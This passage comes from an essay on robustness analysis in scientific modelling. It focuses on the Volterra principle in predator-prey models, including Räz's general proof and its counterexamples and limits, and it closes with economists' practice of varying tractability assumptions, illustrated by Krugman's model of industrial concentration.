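The calculation assumes that mutations are perfectly neutral and that each site in the DNA changes independently of the others. This is almost never strictly true, but the calculation was still useful to the geneticists John McDonald and Martin Kreitman in 1991. They compared DNA changes that alter a protein with silent changes, which do not. If all the changes are neutral, the ratio of protein-altering to silent changes should be the same between species as within a species. In a fruit fly gene, they found proportionally more protein-altering changes between species, and concluded that natural selection had favoured some of them.

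McDonald and Kreitman's use of the neutral model is a good example of a false model helping scientists learn something true, but a weaker example of confirmation by robustness. They didn't rely on agreement among several models, and they learned about selection because the data departed from what the neutral model implied. The DNA sequences were the evidence, and the model made it possible to interpret them. Plutynski is right that discovery and justification are hard to separate in this case, but observation was still necessary.

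### Orzack's later criticism

Orzack continued to criticize Levins, partly over the claim that no model can maximize generality, realism and precision together. This claim matters here because it was one of Levins's reasons for using several models. Orzack and Sober had argued that adding a term can make a model more general and more realistic at no cost in precision. They compared

dN/dt = rN and dN/dt = rN + aN²,

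where N is the size of the population, r is its growth rate and a is the effect of crowding. The longer equation covers every case that the shorter one covers, because a can be zero, and it includes an additional cause.

Levins replied that he had never denied that a poor model can improve in all three respects. He claimed that such improvements run out, after which a gain in one respect requires a loss in another. He also denied that zero is just another value of a. With r at 0.1 and a at −0.00001, for example, the population settles at 10,000, but with a at exactly zero it grows forever. A biologist who adds the term has another cause to look for and measure.

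Orzack (2005), in *What, If Anything, Is “The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology?”*, held that the trade-off claim is logically incoherent, leads to an arbitrary classification of models and gives modellers no useful guidance. Even if he is right, researchers who don't yet have an adequate model would still have to decide what to believe on the basis of several inadequate ones, so the question about confirmation would remain.

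Orzack and McLoone (2019), in *Modeling in Biology*, criticized the search for robust predictions more directly. They argued that Levins's advice suited the biology of the 1960s, when data were scarce. Biologists now often look for a single model that fits the particular system they study, and its predictions need not hold in any other model. Researchers who reconstruct evolutionary trees, for instance, routinely search for the model that makes the observed traits most probable. Orzack and McLoone also found that few biologists cite Levins. Google Scholar listed about 20,800 articles from 2017 with "biology" and "modeling" in the title or abstract, and 78 of them cited his paper. They admitted they couldn't tell whether the other authors had rejected it, had never heard of it or thought it too obvious to mention.

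Citation counts don't show whether an inference is sound, and plentiful data don't make shared idealizations harmless. A statistical method that selects the best of several models compares only the candidates that the researcher supplies. If they all contain the same false assumption, the selected model will too, and the researcher will find this out only if its predictions fail or someone questions the assumption.

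### Learning from a derivation

Brian McLoone, Orzack and Sober made a more technical objection in 2025. In standard probability theory, every logical truth has a probability of 1. If a set of assumptions entails R, the fact that it does is a logical truth. A researcher who derives R from one more model has therefore learned something that already had a probability of 1, and learning it can't change the probability of anything else.

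Lehtinen answers that the standard theory describes a reasoner who already knows every consequence of every assumption, which real modellers don't. Someone who hasn't worked out 37 × 43 may reasonably doubt that it is more than 1,500, and should stop doubting on finding that it is 1,591. Similarly, if a modeller suspects that R depends on some false assumption and then derives R without it, it seems reasonable for the modeller to become more confident that R depends on the core.

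But we learn nothing about the world from the multiplication, and Lehtinen grants that we learn nothing about it from the derivation either. He calls the gain "non-empirical confirmation". If a field survey supports R, its findings are equally probable, given R, whether R holds in one model or in fifty, so robustness doesn't make the survey stronger evidence for R. Any empirical support has to come from observations that bear on the core or, Lehtinen adds, on another result that depends on the same core.

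The two sides are now fairly close. Levins and his defenders have a good case that comparing models can support the conditional claim "if C, then R". Orzack and Sober are right that the comparison provides no evidence that C is true. Both matter to anyone who wants to know whether R is true, because

P(R) = P(C) × P(R | C) + P(not C) × P(R | not C),

where P(R | C) is the probability of R given C. Suppose that comparing models raises P(R | C) from 0.6 to 0.9. If observations have made C 90% probable, the first product rises from 0.54 to 0.81, which is a large gain. If C is only 10% probable, it rises from 0.06 to 0.09. The probability of R then depends almost entirely on what happens in systems without the core, and none of the models in the comparison describes such a system.

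## Does the Volterra principle show the method working?

During the First World War, fishing in the Adriatic fell sharply. The Italian biologist Umberto D'Ancona compiled records from the fish markets and found that predators, such as sharks and rays, made up a larger share of the catch during the war than before it. When fishing recovered, their share fell again. Less fishing should mean more fish, but it isn't obvious why it should favour predators. The mathematician Vito Volterra, D'Ancona's future father-in-law, set out to explain the shift.

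His answer became a favourite example of a robust theorem. *The Volterra Principle Generalized* (Räz 2017) states that if people continuously remove a constant proportion of both predators and prey, the average number of predators falls relative to the average number of prey. Volterra called this his third law, and ecologists now call it the Volterra principle. In a stronger version, the prey also become more numerous in absolute terms, even though people are killing more of them. This doesn't follow from the weaker version, because a sea that goes from 10 prey and 10 predators to 8 and 4 has shifted towards prey but has fewer of them. Records of each group's share of the catch support only the weaker version.

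### The original model

Volterra and D'Ancona saw little prospect of settling the matter by experiment, because nobody can isolate the fish in a sea from outside influences. Volterra worked from equations instead. Alfred Lotka, in the United States, arrived at the same ones independently, so ecologists call this the Lotka-Volterra model:

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = abVP − mP

Here V is the number of prey, P is the number of predators, and dV/dt and dP/dt are the rates at which these numbers change. Without predators, the prey grow at the rate r. Each predator catches prey at the rate aV, so it eats twice as much when prey are twice as common. Together, the predators catch prey at the rate aVP. Each prey caught yields b new predators, and predators die at the rate m.

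Both numbers hold steady when r = aP and abV = m, which gives

P = r/a and V = m/(ab).

Oddly, the equilibrium number of predators depends on how fast the prey breed and not on how fast the predators die, because the prey hold steady only if there are exactly enough predators to eat their surplus. Likewise, the predators hold steady only if there are exactly enough prey for predator births to match deaths.

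If r = 1, a = 0.1, b = 0.5 and m = 0.5, the model is in equilibrium at 10 prey and 10 predators. A pesticide or a fishing fleet that kills both at a rate of 0.2 lowers r to 0.8 and raises m to 0.7. The equilibrium moves to 14 prey and 8 predators. Weisberg follows the ratio of predators to prey, which equals rb/m and here falls from 1 to about 0.57.

However, populations in this model are rarely in balance. When prey are plentiful, predators multiply until they have eaten most of the prey, then starve, and the prey recover, in a cycle that repeats forever. The balance point still gives the average populations over a cycle. Dividing the prey equation by V gives the prey's growth rate per head, r − aP. Over a complete cycle the prey return to their starting number, so this growth rate must average zero, and P must average r/a. The same reasoning gives an average of m/(ab) for the prey.

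This also means that a single spraying has no lasting effect on the averages. It moves the populations to a different cycle around the same balance point. Only continued killing, which changes r and m, shifts the averages.

### Adding crowding and full stomachs

The endless cycles are a serious weakness of the model. Their size depends only on the starting numbers, so if chance pushes a population into a larger cycle, it stays there. Räz reports that many mathematical biologists reject the model as a realistic description, mainly because small additions to the equations change its behaviour completely. According to a free textbook from the Canadian publisher BCcampus, most ecosystems do not cycle in this way. If the principle depended on the same false assumptions as the cycles, we would have little reason to believe it.

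One of those assumptions is that the prey never run short of food or space. Weisberg examined a model that limits them to a carrying capacity, the K of the logistic equation:

dV/dt = rV(1 − V/K) − aVP.

The predator equation stays the same, so the prey still balance at m/(ab). The predators now balance at (r/a)(1 − V/K). With K at 100, the same pesticide raises the prey from 10 to 14 and lowers the predators from 9 to 6.88. If we instead leave r alone and subtract the poisoned prey as a separate term, the prey still rise to 14 and the predators still fall, to 6.6.

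The endless cycles, by contrast, disappear. With these numbers and no pesticide, small swings shrink by more than a third in each cycle, and the populations settle at 10 prey and 9 predators. A larger K slows the settling but doesn't prevent it.

Another result of the original model fails when crowding among the prey is added. If hunters kill only predators, raising m to 0.7 and leaving r at 1, the original model puts the prey at 14 and leaves the average number of predators at 10, because the larger food supply makes up for all the extra deaths. With crowding, the food supply no longer makes up for all of them, and the predators fall from 9 to 8.6. Someone using only the original model could not have known that its prediction about killing both species was more robust than its prediction about killing only predators.

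The principle also holds only when the killing is moderate. In the version that subtracts poisoned prey separately, the prey increase from 10 to 25 as the killing rate rises from 0 to 0.75, at which point the predators die out. Higher rates reduce the prey, which also die out at a rate of 1. Pesticides can therefore work, but too small a dose may leave more pests than no dose at all.

Weisberg's next model also limits how much a predator can eat. It replaces the catch per predator, aV, with

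c(1 − e^(−aV/c)),

where c is the most prey that one predator can catch per unit of time. When prey are scarce this is close to aV, and when they are abundant it levels off at c. If c is 10 and K is still 100, the pesticide moves the prey from about 10.5 to 15.1 and the predators from about 9.4 to 7.3.

If c is only 3, the balance point becomes unstable. Swings then grow until the populations settle into a limit cycle, a repeating cycle whose size doesn't depend on the starting populations. The balance point no longer gives the averages, so the simple algebra is not enough. Weisberg reports that the principle still holds in this model, although he doesn't show the calculation.

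Other researchers have extended the list. Boyce, Carpentier and Linnell (2025), in *Coexisting with large carnivores based on the Volterra principle*, cite models with crowding among predators, random disturbances, different harvesting strategies and several predators competing for the same prey, and the principle holds in all of them.

### What do the models share?

Weisberg needed a core to turn this agreement into a robust theorem. He took it from the ecologist Joan Roughgarden, who wrote in a textbook that the prey's growth rate mostly controls predator abundance and the predators' death rate mostly controls prey abundance. The formulas r/a and m/(ab) show this clearly.

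The proposed core, though, is close to a restatement of the result. Anyone told that prey numbers rise with the predators' death rate, and that a pesticide raises that death rate, can work out that the pesticide will increase prey numbers. Most of the biology is in finding out why each species' abundance should depend on the other's rates in this way.

Weisberg and Reisman later gave a more informative version. They called a system negatively coupled if more predators mean fewer prey and more prey mean more predators. They defined a general biocide as anything that raises the predators' death rate and lowers the prey's birth rate. Their theorem is that, other things equal, a general biocide in a negatively coupled system of two species will increase the prey and decrease the predators. A field biologist could check for negative coupling without already knowing the biocide's effect. Weisberg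 and Reisman did not settle how far this theorem extends, according to Räz, who then proved a general version for a class of equations.

### Simulating one animal at a time

All of these models treat a population as a quantity that changes smoothly. To test the principle in a different mathematical framework, Weisberg and Reisman used individual-based models, which are computer simulations that track every animal. In these simulations, space is divided into separate locations, time advances in steps, and what happens to each animal depends partly on chance. There is usually no formula for the averages, so the modeller has to run the simulation and count the animals.

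One of their two simulations adds a biocide to a model of wolves and sheep that comes with NetLogo, a program for building such simulations. In the version of the NetLogo model closest to Lotka and Volterra's, wolves get energy by eating sheep, and sheep by eating grass. An animal that runs out of energy dies, and grass takes a fixed time to grow back. The other simulation is a model of "stable probabilistic predation", which is the name of its file. Weisberg and Reisman found that the Volterra principle held in this framework too, and concluded that it has representational robustness.

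Houkes and Vaesen object to how Weisberg and Reisman reached their result. In an intermediate version of the simulation, one or both species died out whatever the parameter values, so the principle could not hold. Weisberg and Reisman did not count this against the principle. They looked for a simulation in which both species survive, and found one after adding a carrying capacity.

According to Houkes and Vaesen, this was predictable. Weisberg and Reisman regarded the principle as well documented in nature, so when a simulation didn't show it, they had reason to doubt the simulation. Agreement with the principle then became a design requirement, which made a simulation that met it poor evidence for the principle. For example, suppose each version of a simulation has a 50% chance of showing some result by accident. A modeller who tries up to three independent versions and stops at the first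 success will get the result 87.5% of the time.

The objection is fair, but how much it matters depends on what the modellers selected for. Weisberg and Reisman required both species to survive, but they did not require the balance to shift towards the prey, and a simulation in which both species survived could still have failed to show that shift. Their result therefore supports a conditional claim about systems in which predators and prey persist together.

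The failed version also suggests that the principle may need something like crowding when animals come in whole numbers, even though crowding makes no difference to it in the equations. Nothing in the original equations pulls a large cycle back towards a smaller one, so chance births and deaths can push the populations into ever larger swings. Unlike a species in the equations, a simulated species can't recover from a fraction of an animal, so these swings can drive it extinct. A carrying capacity damps the swings and makes extinction less likely.

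### Fish markets, orchards and hunting grounds

The statistician Egon Pearson reviewed the work of Lotka, Volterra and D'Ancona in *The application of the theory of differential equations* (1927) and doubted that the Adriatic fishery statistics were enough to confirm Volterra's assumptions.

There are good reasons to be cautious about the data, which came from the markets of Trieste, Venice and Fiume, now Rijeka. According to GBIF's *Historical landings from the Rijeka (Croatia) fish market between 1914 and 1932*, an entry in an international database of species records, these markets received almost all the fish caught in the northern Adriatic. But landings also depend on where boats can safely go and what people will buy, and a war affects both. Some of the market categories combine several species. The war was also a single interruption, and Volterra built his model to explain its effect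 on the catch, so explaining that effect is not an independent test of the model. Boyce and colleagues cite later work that found the same pattern in the fishery 80 years on, which adds some support.

Insect pests provide a more striking case. The cottony cushion scale is an insect that feeds on citrus trees. California's growers had controlled it since the late nineteenth century with the vedalia beetle, an imported ladybird that eats it. Boyce and colleagues report that spraying with DDT after the Second World War increased the scale insect population and reduced the ladybird population.

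This fits the stronger version of the principle, but that version is surprising because prey increase even though the poison kills them too. If DDT killed far more beetles than scale insects, the rebound is what anyone would expect after the loss of a predator. A brief outbreak after one spraying also differs from a higher average under continued spraying. A proper test would require knowing how many of each species the poison killed and following both for several generations.

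Boyce and colleagues want wildlife managers to use the principle, but they acknowledge that few people have tested it in the field. In Alberta, where hunters kill both elk and wolves, elk have increased since the wolves recovered more than 30 years ago. In the Rocky Mountains, elk have declined as grizzly bears, which are protected and eat elk calves, have increased. After Sweden sharply reduced lynx hunting, lynx increased and the roe deer population grew more slowly. Norway kept hunting lynx, and its roe deer numbers have been fairly stable.

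These cases suggest that predators matter, but none compares heavier killing of both species with lighter killing of both. Sweden changed only the hunting of the predator. In Alberta, elk increased after wolves had recovered, whereas the principle is about changes that raise one population and lower the other. Boyce and colleagues call the lynx evidence circumstantial.

They also describe failures. Decades of predator control in Alaska have not produced the hoped-for increase in moose harvests. The principle may fail where animals migrate, where fear of predators changes how prey behave, or where predators have other prey. The populations of snowshoe hares and Canadian lynx, a famous predator-prey pair, also depend on the plants that the hares eat. These exceptions are sensible, but biologists need to identify them before they look at the outcome. Otherwise they can count every success as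 support for the principle and explain away every failure.

### Wolves on the ice

Sagoff (2015), in *Are there general causal forces in ecology?*, doubts that Lotka-Volterra models describe a general force. He argues that a model of such a force should make roughly correct predictions and, when it fails, should usually lead researchers to whatever interfered. He thinks Lotka-Volterra models fail this test, whereas economists' law of supply passes it because production usually rises with price and the textbooks list the few kinds of exception.

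One of Sagoff's main examples is Isle Royale, an island in Lake Superior where researchers have followed wolves and moose since 1959. It should suit the model well because it has one main predator, one main prey and little human interference. But by early 2014 only eight or nine adult wolves were left, and researchers hoped that an ice bridge would bring new ones from Canada. Instead, a female in prime breeding condition crossed the ice to the mainland, where a stray shot from a pellet gun killed her. Sagoff does not deny that predation has an effect, but he argues that accidents and other outside events so overwhelm it at well-studied sites that nobody can tell how much predation matters.

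Isle Royale bears on whether the core is present there, but it doesn't directly test the Volterra principle, because nobody increased the killing of both species and observed the result. If winter ice and bad luck largely determine the number of wolves, the growth rate of the moose does not mostly control it. In that case Weisberg's theorem doesn't apply to the island, though it could still hold elsewhere.

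Sagoff's example from Minnesota is less damaging. A study there found that people had caused 80% of the wolf deaths it identified, and he asks how predator-prey equations could apply to such a population. But the Volterra principle is about killing by people, which enters the equations as a higher predator death rate, m.

### What the agreement added

Comparing the models shows that the endless cycles in the original model depend on the absence of crowding, while the shift towards prey does not. Evidence against the cycles is therefore not evidence against the principle. This answers a critic who could reasonably have said that the original model is wrong about the cycles, so nobody should trust what it implies about fishing. Field studies would have struggled to establish this, because nobody can remove crowding from a real sea. The models did not, however, supply any new observations of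 fish, insects or wolves.

The comparison did much less to test the assumptions that the models shared. Weisberg's three sets of equations, for example, all describe closed populations. Suppose that a poison hits the prey harder than the predators, lowering r from 1 to 0.5 and raising m from 0.5 to 0.55. In the original model, the prey equilibrium rises from 10 to 11. Now let two predators immigrate per unit of time, adding 2 to the predator equation. The prey equilibrium then falls from 6 without the poison to 3 with it, even though the system is still negatively coupled and the poison is still a general biocide. Adding crowding or satiation to a closed model would not have revealed this effect of immigration.

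Houkes and Vaesen make a broader point about such limits with an example from technology. Researchers have used Lotka-Volterra equations for competing species to model how technologies compete, including how ballpoints replaced fountain pens. In 1995, P. P. Saviotti and G. S. Mani simulated many technologies competing in this way. When competition was intense, old technologies disappeared at least as fast as new ones arrived, over a range of parameter values.

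Houkes and Vaesen argue that the quick disappearance of mobile phones from the market may not be a sign of competition, because models without competition, in which customers copy one another, might also explain it. Saviotti and Mani assumed competition in every run, so the agreement among the runs could not make that assumption more credible.

They likewise conclude that agreement among Lotka-Volterra models of predators and prey can support the Volterra principle, but only for systems that researchers already have independent reason to describe with such models. Growers who have watched vedalia beetles clear the scale insects from an orchard have such a reason. Sagoff disputes that anyone has one for Isle Royale.

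## What does a proof for a whole class of models add to a check of several?

Weisberg checked the Volterra principle in three sets of equations, but equations for predators and prey can take infinitely many forms. Räz therefore defined a model class, a set of all models that meet certain general conditions, and proved that the principle holds for every model in it.

### The theorem and its proof

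The class is based on equations that the biologist G. F. Gause proposed in 1934. Write x for the number of prey and y for the number of predators:

dx/dt = r x f(x) − p(x) y

dy/dt = p(x) y − m y

As before, r sets the growth rate of the prey and m is the death rate of the predators. The function f(x) describes how crowding affects prey growth, and p(x) is the amount of prey each predator catches per unit of time. The equations use units in which one unit of prey eaten yields one new predator, which keeps them short.

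Räz assumed general properties of f and p rather than particular formulas. He assumed that f is positive when there are no prey and never increases as prey become more common, so additional prey never help the others to grow. He also assumed that p is zero when there are no prey and always increases, so predators catch more when prey are more common. Both functions must have a slope everywhere.

The predators hold steady when p(x) = m. Because p always increases, only one number of prey satisfies this, which we can call x\*. The prey hold steady when their growth equals the total catch, so r x\* f(x\*) = m y\*. Dividing both sides by m x\* gives the ratio of predators to prey:

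y\*/x\* = r f(x\*)/m.

Now let a pesticide or a fishing fleet lower r, though not to zero, and raise m. The predator population can stay constant only if each predator catches more than before, which requires more prey, so x\* rises. Since f never increases, f(x\*) falls or stays the same. The top of the fraction is therefore smaller and the bottom larger, so the ratio falls. This completes the proof, provided that both species can still coexist. If the predators now need more prey than the environment can support, they die out.

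The proof also has a simple biological meaning. At equilibrium, each predator has to eat m units of prey per unit of time to make up for predator deaths, and each unit of prey produces a surplus of r f(x\*). When predators die faster, each of them has to eat more. The killing also reduces the surplus from each unit of prey, and crowding may reduce it further. So a given number of prey supports fewer predators.

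### Why the earlier models agreed

Weisberg's equations are all special cases. With suitable units, the original Lotka-Volterra model has f(x) = 1 and p(x) = x. Adding crowding changes f to 1 − x/K, and adding satiation changes p to 1 − e^(−x). In every case, f is constant or decreasing in x, and p is increasing in x.

Räz concludes that these models were not really independent and agree because they belong to the same type. Similarly, someone who measures the angles of three triangles will find that they add up to 180 degrees each time. The measurements may suggest a theorem, but once someone has proved it, they learn nothing more about the angle sum by measuring a fourth triangle.

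The checks were still worth making. Before the proof, an ecologist could reasonably have suspected that the principle depended on assuming that predators have unlimited appetites, and Weisberg's satiation model gave a reason to doubt that. Räz sees robustness analysis as a way of finding general results by looking at examples. He suggests looking for a general model when several models in one mathematical framework yield exactly the same property by similar derivations.

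A general proof also covers combinations of changes. Modellers often replace one false assumption at a time, but a result that survives each replacement separately can still fail when all of them are made together. Räz's proof holds for any permitted f combined with any permitted p, so it covers every alternative within the class, as Levins's formula required. Engineers seek similar coverage when they verify a controller for every model in a specified set.

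Sometimes there may be no general result. Räz borrows an example of a mathematical coincidence from the philosopher Marc Lange: the thirteenth digit of both π and e is 9, and nobody knows of a common reason. If two models yield the same result by coincidence, each may do without a different idealization, while any single model that explains the result needs at least one of the two. A modeller who fails to find a general proof can't be sure that none exists, because the proof may simply be difficult.

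### Which assumptions do the work?

Räz's conditions are easier to investigate than Weisberg's proposed core, which came close to restating the principle. A biologist can measure how much predators catch and how fast prey multiply at different prey densities without knowing what a pesticide would do.

The proof also shows where the principle might fail. It might fail if f increases, meaning that prey multiply faster per head when there are more of them. Räz thinks this is reasonable when the prey population is small, though it can't continue without limit. The principle might also fail if p decreases, which can happen if prey are toxic or interfere with hunting when there are many of them. There may then be two equilibria, or none.

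Räz describes his assumptions as minimal and says that the theorem fails if they are weakened further. This is a little too strong. Since p(x\*) = m, we can also write the ratio as

y\*/x\* = r f(x\*)/p(x\*).

As long as p increases, the ratio falls if f(x)/p(x) does not rise as prey become more numerous. This condition holds if f never increases, and also if f increases by a smaller percentage than p does. So the principle can still hold when prey benefit somewhat from being more numerous.

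### Ratios and absolute numbers

The theorem is about the ratio. In the stronger, absolute version of the principle, prey become more numerous and predators less numerous. Prey increase in every model in the class, because a higher m always requires a higher x\*, but predators do not decrease in every model.

Suppose that p(x) = x/(1 + x), so a predator catches more as prey become more common but never more than one unit per unit of time. Let f(x) = 1 − x/10. A pesticide lowers r from 1 to 0.9 and raises m from 1/2 to 2/3. The equilibrium number of prey then rises from 1 to 2, which may stand for thousands or millions of animals. The equilibrium number of predators rises too, from

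1 × 1 × 0.9/(1/2) = 1.8

to

0.9 × 2 × 0.8/(2/3) = 2.16.

The ratio of predators to prey falls from 1.8 to 1.08, as the theorem requires. But the number of predators at this equilibrium rises, because the total surplus that the prey produce grows by 60%, from 0.9 to 1.44, while the amount each predator needs grows by only a third.

In ecology, a hydra effect is an increase in a population caused by a higher death rate. Sieber and Hilker, in *The hydra effect in predator-prey models*, found that it typically occurs in Gause-type models whenever the populations cycle. They also noted that there was almost no evidence of it in natural or laboratory populations.

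The populations in this example do cycle, because both equilibria are unstable. The example belongs to a well-known family, the Rosenzweig-MacArthur models. De Leenheer (2019) explains in *Global analysis of a predator-prey model with variable predator search rate* that in these models, either the populations always settle at the coexistence equilibrium, or that equilibrium is unstable and they settle into a single repeating cycle. De Leenheer proved the same for a modified version in which the predators' search rate depends on the number of prey.

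In a cycle, what matters to a fishery or a farmer is the average, which may differ from the equilibrium. The equations do place some limits on it. Over a complete cycle, predators gain as many members as they lose, so the average total catch equals m times the average number of predators. Prey also return to where they started, so the average catch equals the average of r x f(x). It follows that

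average y/average x = (r/m) × (average of x f(x))/(average x).

The last fraction is an average of f that gives more weight to times when prey are numerous. In the original Lotka-Volterra model f is always 1, so this fraction doesn't change, and the ratio of the averages falls along with r/m. In the example above, r/m falls from 2 to 1.35, so the ratio of the averages will fall unless the weighted average of f rises by at least 48%. Whether it does depends on how the pesticide changes the shape of the cycle, and Räz's theorem doesn't settle that.

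Räz points out the same gap in Weisberg's model with satiation, where the theorem covers the equilibrium but not the averages over a limit cycle.

### Can the principle fail when the equilibrium is stable?

One way to avoid the problem of cycles is to consider only stable equilibria, to which populations return after a small disturbance. Räz gives a condition for this. Write f′ and p′ for the slopes of f and p at the equilibrium. When p is increasing, the equilibrium is stable if

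p′/p − f′/f > 1/x.

Here p′/p is the proportional rate at which each predator's catch rises as prey become more numerous, and f′/f is the corresponding rate for f. In the pesticide example, neither equilibrium meets the condition. The left side is about 0.61 before the spraying, when 1/x is 1, and about 0.29 afterwards, when 1/x is 0.5.

Räz says that a model can have a stable equilibrium and still violate the principle. He argues that the principle fails, at least for a small enough reduction in r, when f increases faster than p, and that this is compatible with stability if f is large and p is small. He is right about the compatibility but wrong about when the principle fails, because the ratio depends on proportional changes in f and p, not on their slopes.

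For example, let p(x) = x²/4, and let f(x) = 6 + 2x over the range that matters. At x = 2, the slope of f is 2 and the slope of p is 1. The equilibrium there is stable, since p′/p − f′/f is 0.8 and 1/x is 0.5. If m rises enough to move the prey from 2 to 2.1, f rises by 2%, from 10 to 10.2, while p rises by about 10%, from 1 to 1.1025. The ratio f/p therefore falls from 10 to about 9.25, and any reduction in r lowers the ratio of predators to prey further.

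This always happens for small interventions. At a stable equilibrium, p′/p exceeds f′/f by more than 1/x, so a slight increase in prey raises p by a larger percentage than f, and f/p falls. Räz's stability condition therefore rules out the violation he describes, as long as p is increasing and the rise in m is small. If p is decreasing, the equilibrium can't be stable, because a few extra prey would leave the predators worse fed, the predators would decline, and the prey would increase further.

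The stability condition also implies that after a small intervention at a stable equilibrium, predators decrease in absolute terms as well as relative to prey. The number of predators is r x f(x)/p(x). A slight increase in prey raises the factor x at the proportional rate 1/x, but the condition requires f/p to fall at a faster proportional rate.

A more general result agrees with this. *Hydra effects in stable communities and their implications for system dynamics* (Cortez and Abrams, 2016) showed that a species in a stable community can increase in response to higher mortality only if holding that species at its equilibrium number would destabilize the others. In Räz's models, holding the predators fixed leaves only the prey to vary, and the prey are then stable under the same condition as the whole system. So if the whole system is stable, the predators can't increase in response to higher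 mortality.

Large interventions can still raise the ratio of predators to prey, because they can move a system from one stable equilibrium to another across a range where equilibria are unstable. Suppose p(x) = x, so that an equilibrium is stable wherever f is decreasing. Let f decrease slightly around x = 1, where its value is 1, then increase, and decrease again around x = 4, where its value is 5. If r falls from 1 to 0.9 and m rises from 1 to 4, the ratio of predators to prey rises from 1 to 1.125. Räz's conclusion is therefore correct for large interventions, but only with a rather contrived f.

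The absolute version fails more easily. One counterexample keeps f(x) = 1 − x/10, which satisfies Räz's assumptions, and uses p(x) = x²/(1 + x²), which describes a predator that mostly ignores rare prey. When r falls from 1 to 0.9 and m rises from 0.5 to about 0.97, the prey equilibrium moves from 1 to 6 and the predator equilibrium from 1.8 to about 2.2. The ratio of predators to prey falls from 1.8 to about 0.37, but the number of predators rises. Both equilibria are stable, so populations near either one would return to it, although this doesn't guarantee that a real population would get from the old one to the new one.

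This is a counterexample to Weisberg and Reisman's theorem as worded, under which any negatively coupled system will have fewer predators, other things equal. The system above is negatively coupled, because more predators reduce the growth of the prey and more prey increase the growth of the predators. Räz had already judged the wording incorrect for a different reason. Negative coupling concerns only the interaction between the species, so it places no restriction on f, and the principle can fail if f increases.

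The phrase "other things equal" does not exclude such cases, because nothing outside the system interferes and the only things that change are the two rates that a general biocide changes by definition. Reading the phrase broadly enough to exclude them would make the principle trivially true, since any counterexample could be excluded in the same way.

Lehtinen still uses the absolute version in a much more recent paper, with negative coupling as the core. He adds that a core typically doesn't entail a robust result by itself, so the counterexamples don't refute his general account. But they illustrate how agreement among several models can encourage people to attribute a result to a condition too weak to produce it.

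### What the class leaves out

Räz acknowledges that a general result is only as reliable as the idealizations in the general model. The populations in his class of models are still closed, for instance, and in the earlier example, the immigration of two predators per unit of time was enough to reverse the effect on prey.

The class also assumes that predators don't interfere with one another, since p depends on the number of prey but not on the number of predators. In 1989 the ecologists Roger Arditi and Lev Ginzburg proposed models in which each predator's catch depends on the number of prey per predator, x/y. Ecologists have argued about these models for decades, and Räz left open whether the Volterra principle extends to them.

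The result still holds for the equilibrium ratio. The predators in such a model hold steady when p(x/y) = m. If p is increasing, a higher m requires more prey per predator, so the ratio of predators to prey must fall. But the absolute number of prey can also fall. Suppose that p(u) = 2u/(1 + u), where u is x/y, and f(x) = 1 − x/100. If r falls from 2 to 1.5 and m rises from 1 to 1.1, the prey fall from 50 to 40 and the predators from 50 to about 33, and both equilibria are stable. In every model in Räz's class, the same kind of intervention increases the prey. The claim that killing both predators and prey increases the prey therefore depends on an idealization that his proof leaves in place.

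Another idealization is that all members of a species are alike. In *When individual life history matters*, de Roos (2018) studied what happens when a model distinguishes juveniles from adults. He started from two rules in the usual models of consumers and their food: a higher death rate reduces the number of consumers at equilibrium, and the equilibrium is stable. Both rules hold provided that more food doesn't increase the rate at which new food is produced.

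Adding a juvenile stage to a population model doesn't necessarily change its long-run behavior. De Roos proved that if feeding, maturation and reproduction depend on food in the same way at both stages, apart from constant factors, and juveniles and adults have the same death rate, the mix of the two stabilizes and the population then behaves like one without stages.

But the rules can fail once the model includes the energy that animals need to stay alive. Suppose an adult eats 10 units of food and needs 8 for maintenance, leaving 2 for reproduction. If deaths among its competitors allow it to eat 12, it has 4 left, so by eating 20% more it can produce twice as many offspring. If juveniles and adults differ in how efficiently they use food, a higher death rate can then increase the number of juveniles or the number of adults, and populations can cycle even when the usual models imply stability.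 de Roos points out that these complications are not unusual, since all such animals have to grow up and stay alive.

*When less is more*, a review of experiments and theory, concludes that the evidence supports models with life stages but not models without them. Most of the experiments it covers found that mortality increased the density of a particular stage. This finding matters for the Volterra principle if, for example, a fishery records only adult predators, but it doesn't show that the ratio of all predators to all prey would stay the same or rise.

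The principle is harder even to state when there are more than two species. Volterra proved a version for systems with equal numbers of predator and prey species, under certain technical assumptions. He had to exclude any species that eats some members of the system and is eaten by others, because it would count on both sides of the comparison. Most marine food webs contain many such species. Räz notes that a general proof is difficult when the property needs a new definition in each case.

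The theorem applies only to differential equations. Weisberg and Reisman's simulations of individual animals have no functions f and p that satisfy its conditions, so their agreement with the equations does not follow from the proof. Houkes and colleagues think that models built with different techniques have a stronger intuitive claim to independence, which would make this agreement more valuable than agreement among Weisberg's equations. But a simulation covers only the versions that someone runs. The equations, according to NetLogo's description of its wolf and sheep models, underestimate extinctions in small populations, so a proof about equilibrium ratios is of little use to a manager whose last few predators may die.

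## Does it help to vary the simplifications while the core stays the same?

Räz proved the Volterra principle for a whole class of models, but economists can rarely do this for their results. More often they take a published model, replace one assumption known to be false with another, and check whether the result still follows. In *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010) defended this practice, which can look pointless to outsiders. They argued that economists can collectively carry out robustness analysis this way even if none of them sets out to do so.

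Economists usually have some evidence for a model's substantial assumptions, for instance that goods are costly to transport, but little or none for its tractability assumptions, such as the exact equation for the cost. Kuorikoski and colleagues argue that if the result also follows from a different equation, it more probably depends on the substantial assumptions, and economists have better reason to trust it. The check adds no data, and it is worthless if the substantial assumptions have no empirical support. Unlike Levins, Kuorikoski and colleagues don't require the alternatives to cover every possibility. They argue that each replacement that preserves the result justifies a little more confidence.

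### Why industry gathers in one place

Their example is a model that Paul Krugman published in 1991 to explain why industry concentrates in some regions and leaves others mostly agricultural. It has two identical regions, north and south. Farm workers are split equally between them and can't move, but factory workers can. Each firm makes its own variety of product, and its cost per unit falls as it produces more, so it prefers one large factory to two small ones. Consumers like variety.

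A firm near many customers saves on transport, and workers near many firms have more goods to choose from at lower prices. Firms and workers therefore attract each other. But the farmers in the other region still buy manufactured goods, and a firm that moves there faces less competition.

To make the model solvable, Krugman used a CES utility function, in which a given percentage change in price always changes demand by the same percentage, whatever the starting price. He also used "iceberg" transport costs, in which part of every shipment melts on the way. If a fifth melts, a firm has to send 125 units to deliver 100. This avoids modelling a transport industry.

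Suppose all the factories are in the north and one firm considers moving south. Write t for the fraction of a shipment that arrives and μ for the share of income that people spend on manufactured goods. Let σ measure how readily they switch between varieties, so that with σ = 4 a firm that charges 1% more sells about 4% less. In Krugman's model, the move pays only if

½ t^(μσ) × [(1 + μ) t^(σ−1) + (1 − μ) t^(1−σ)]

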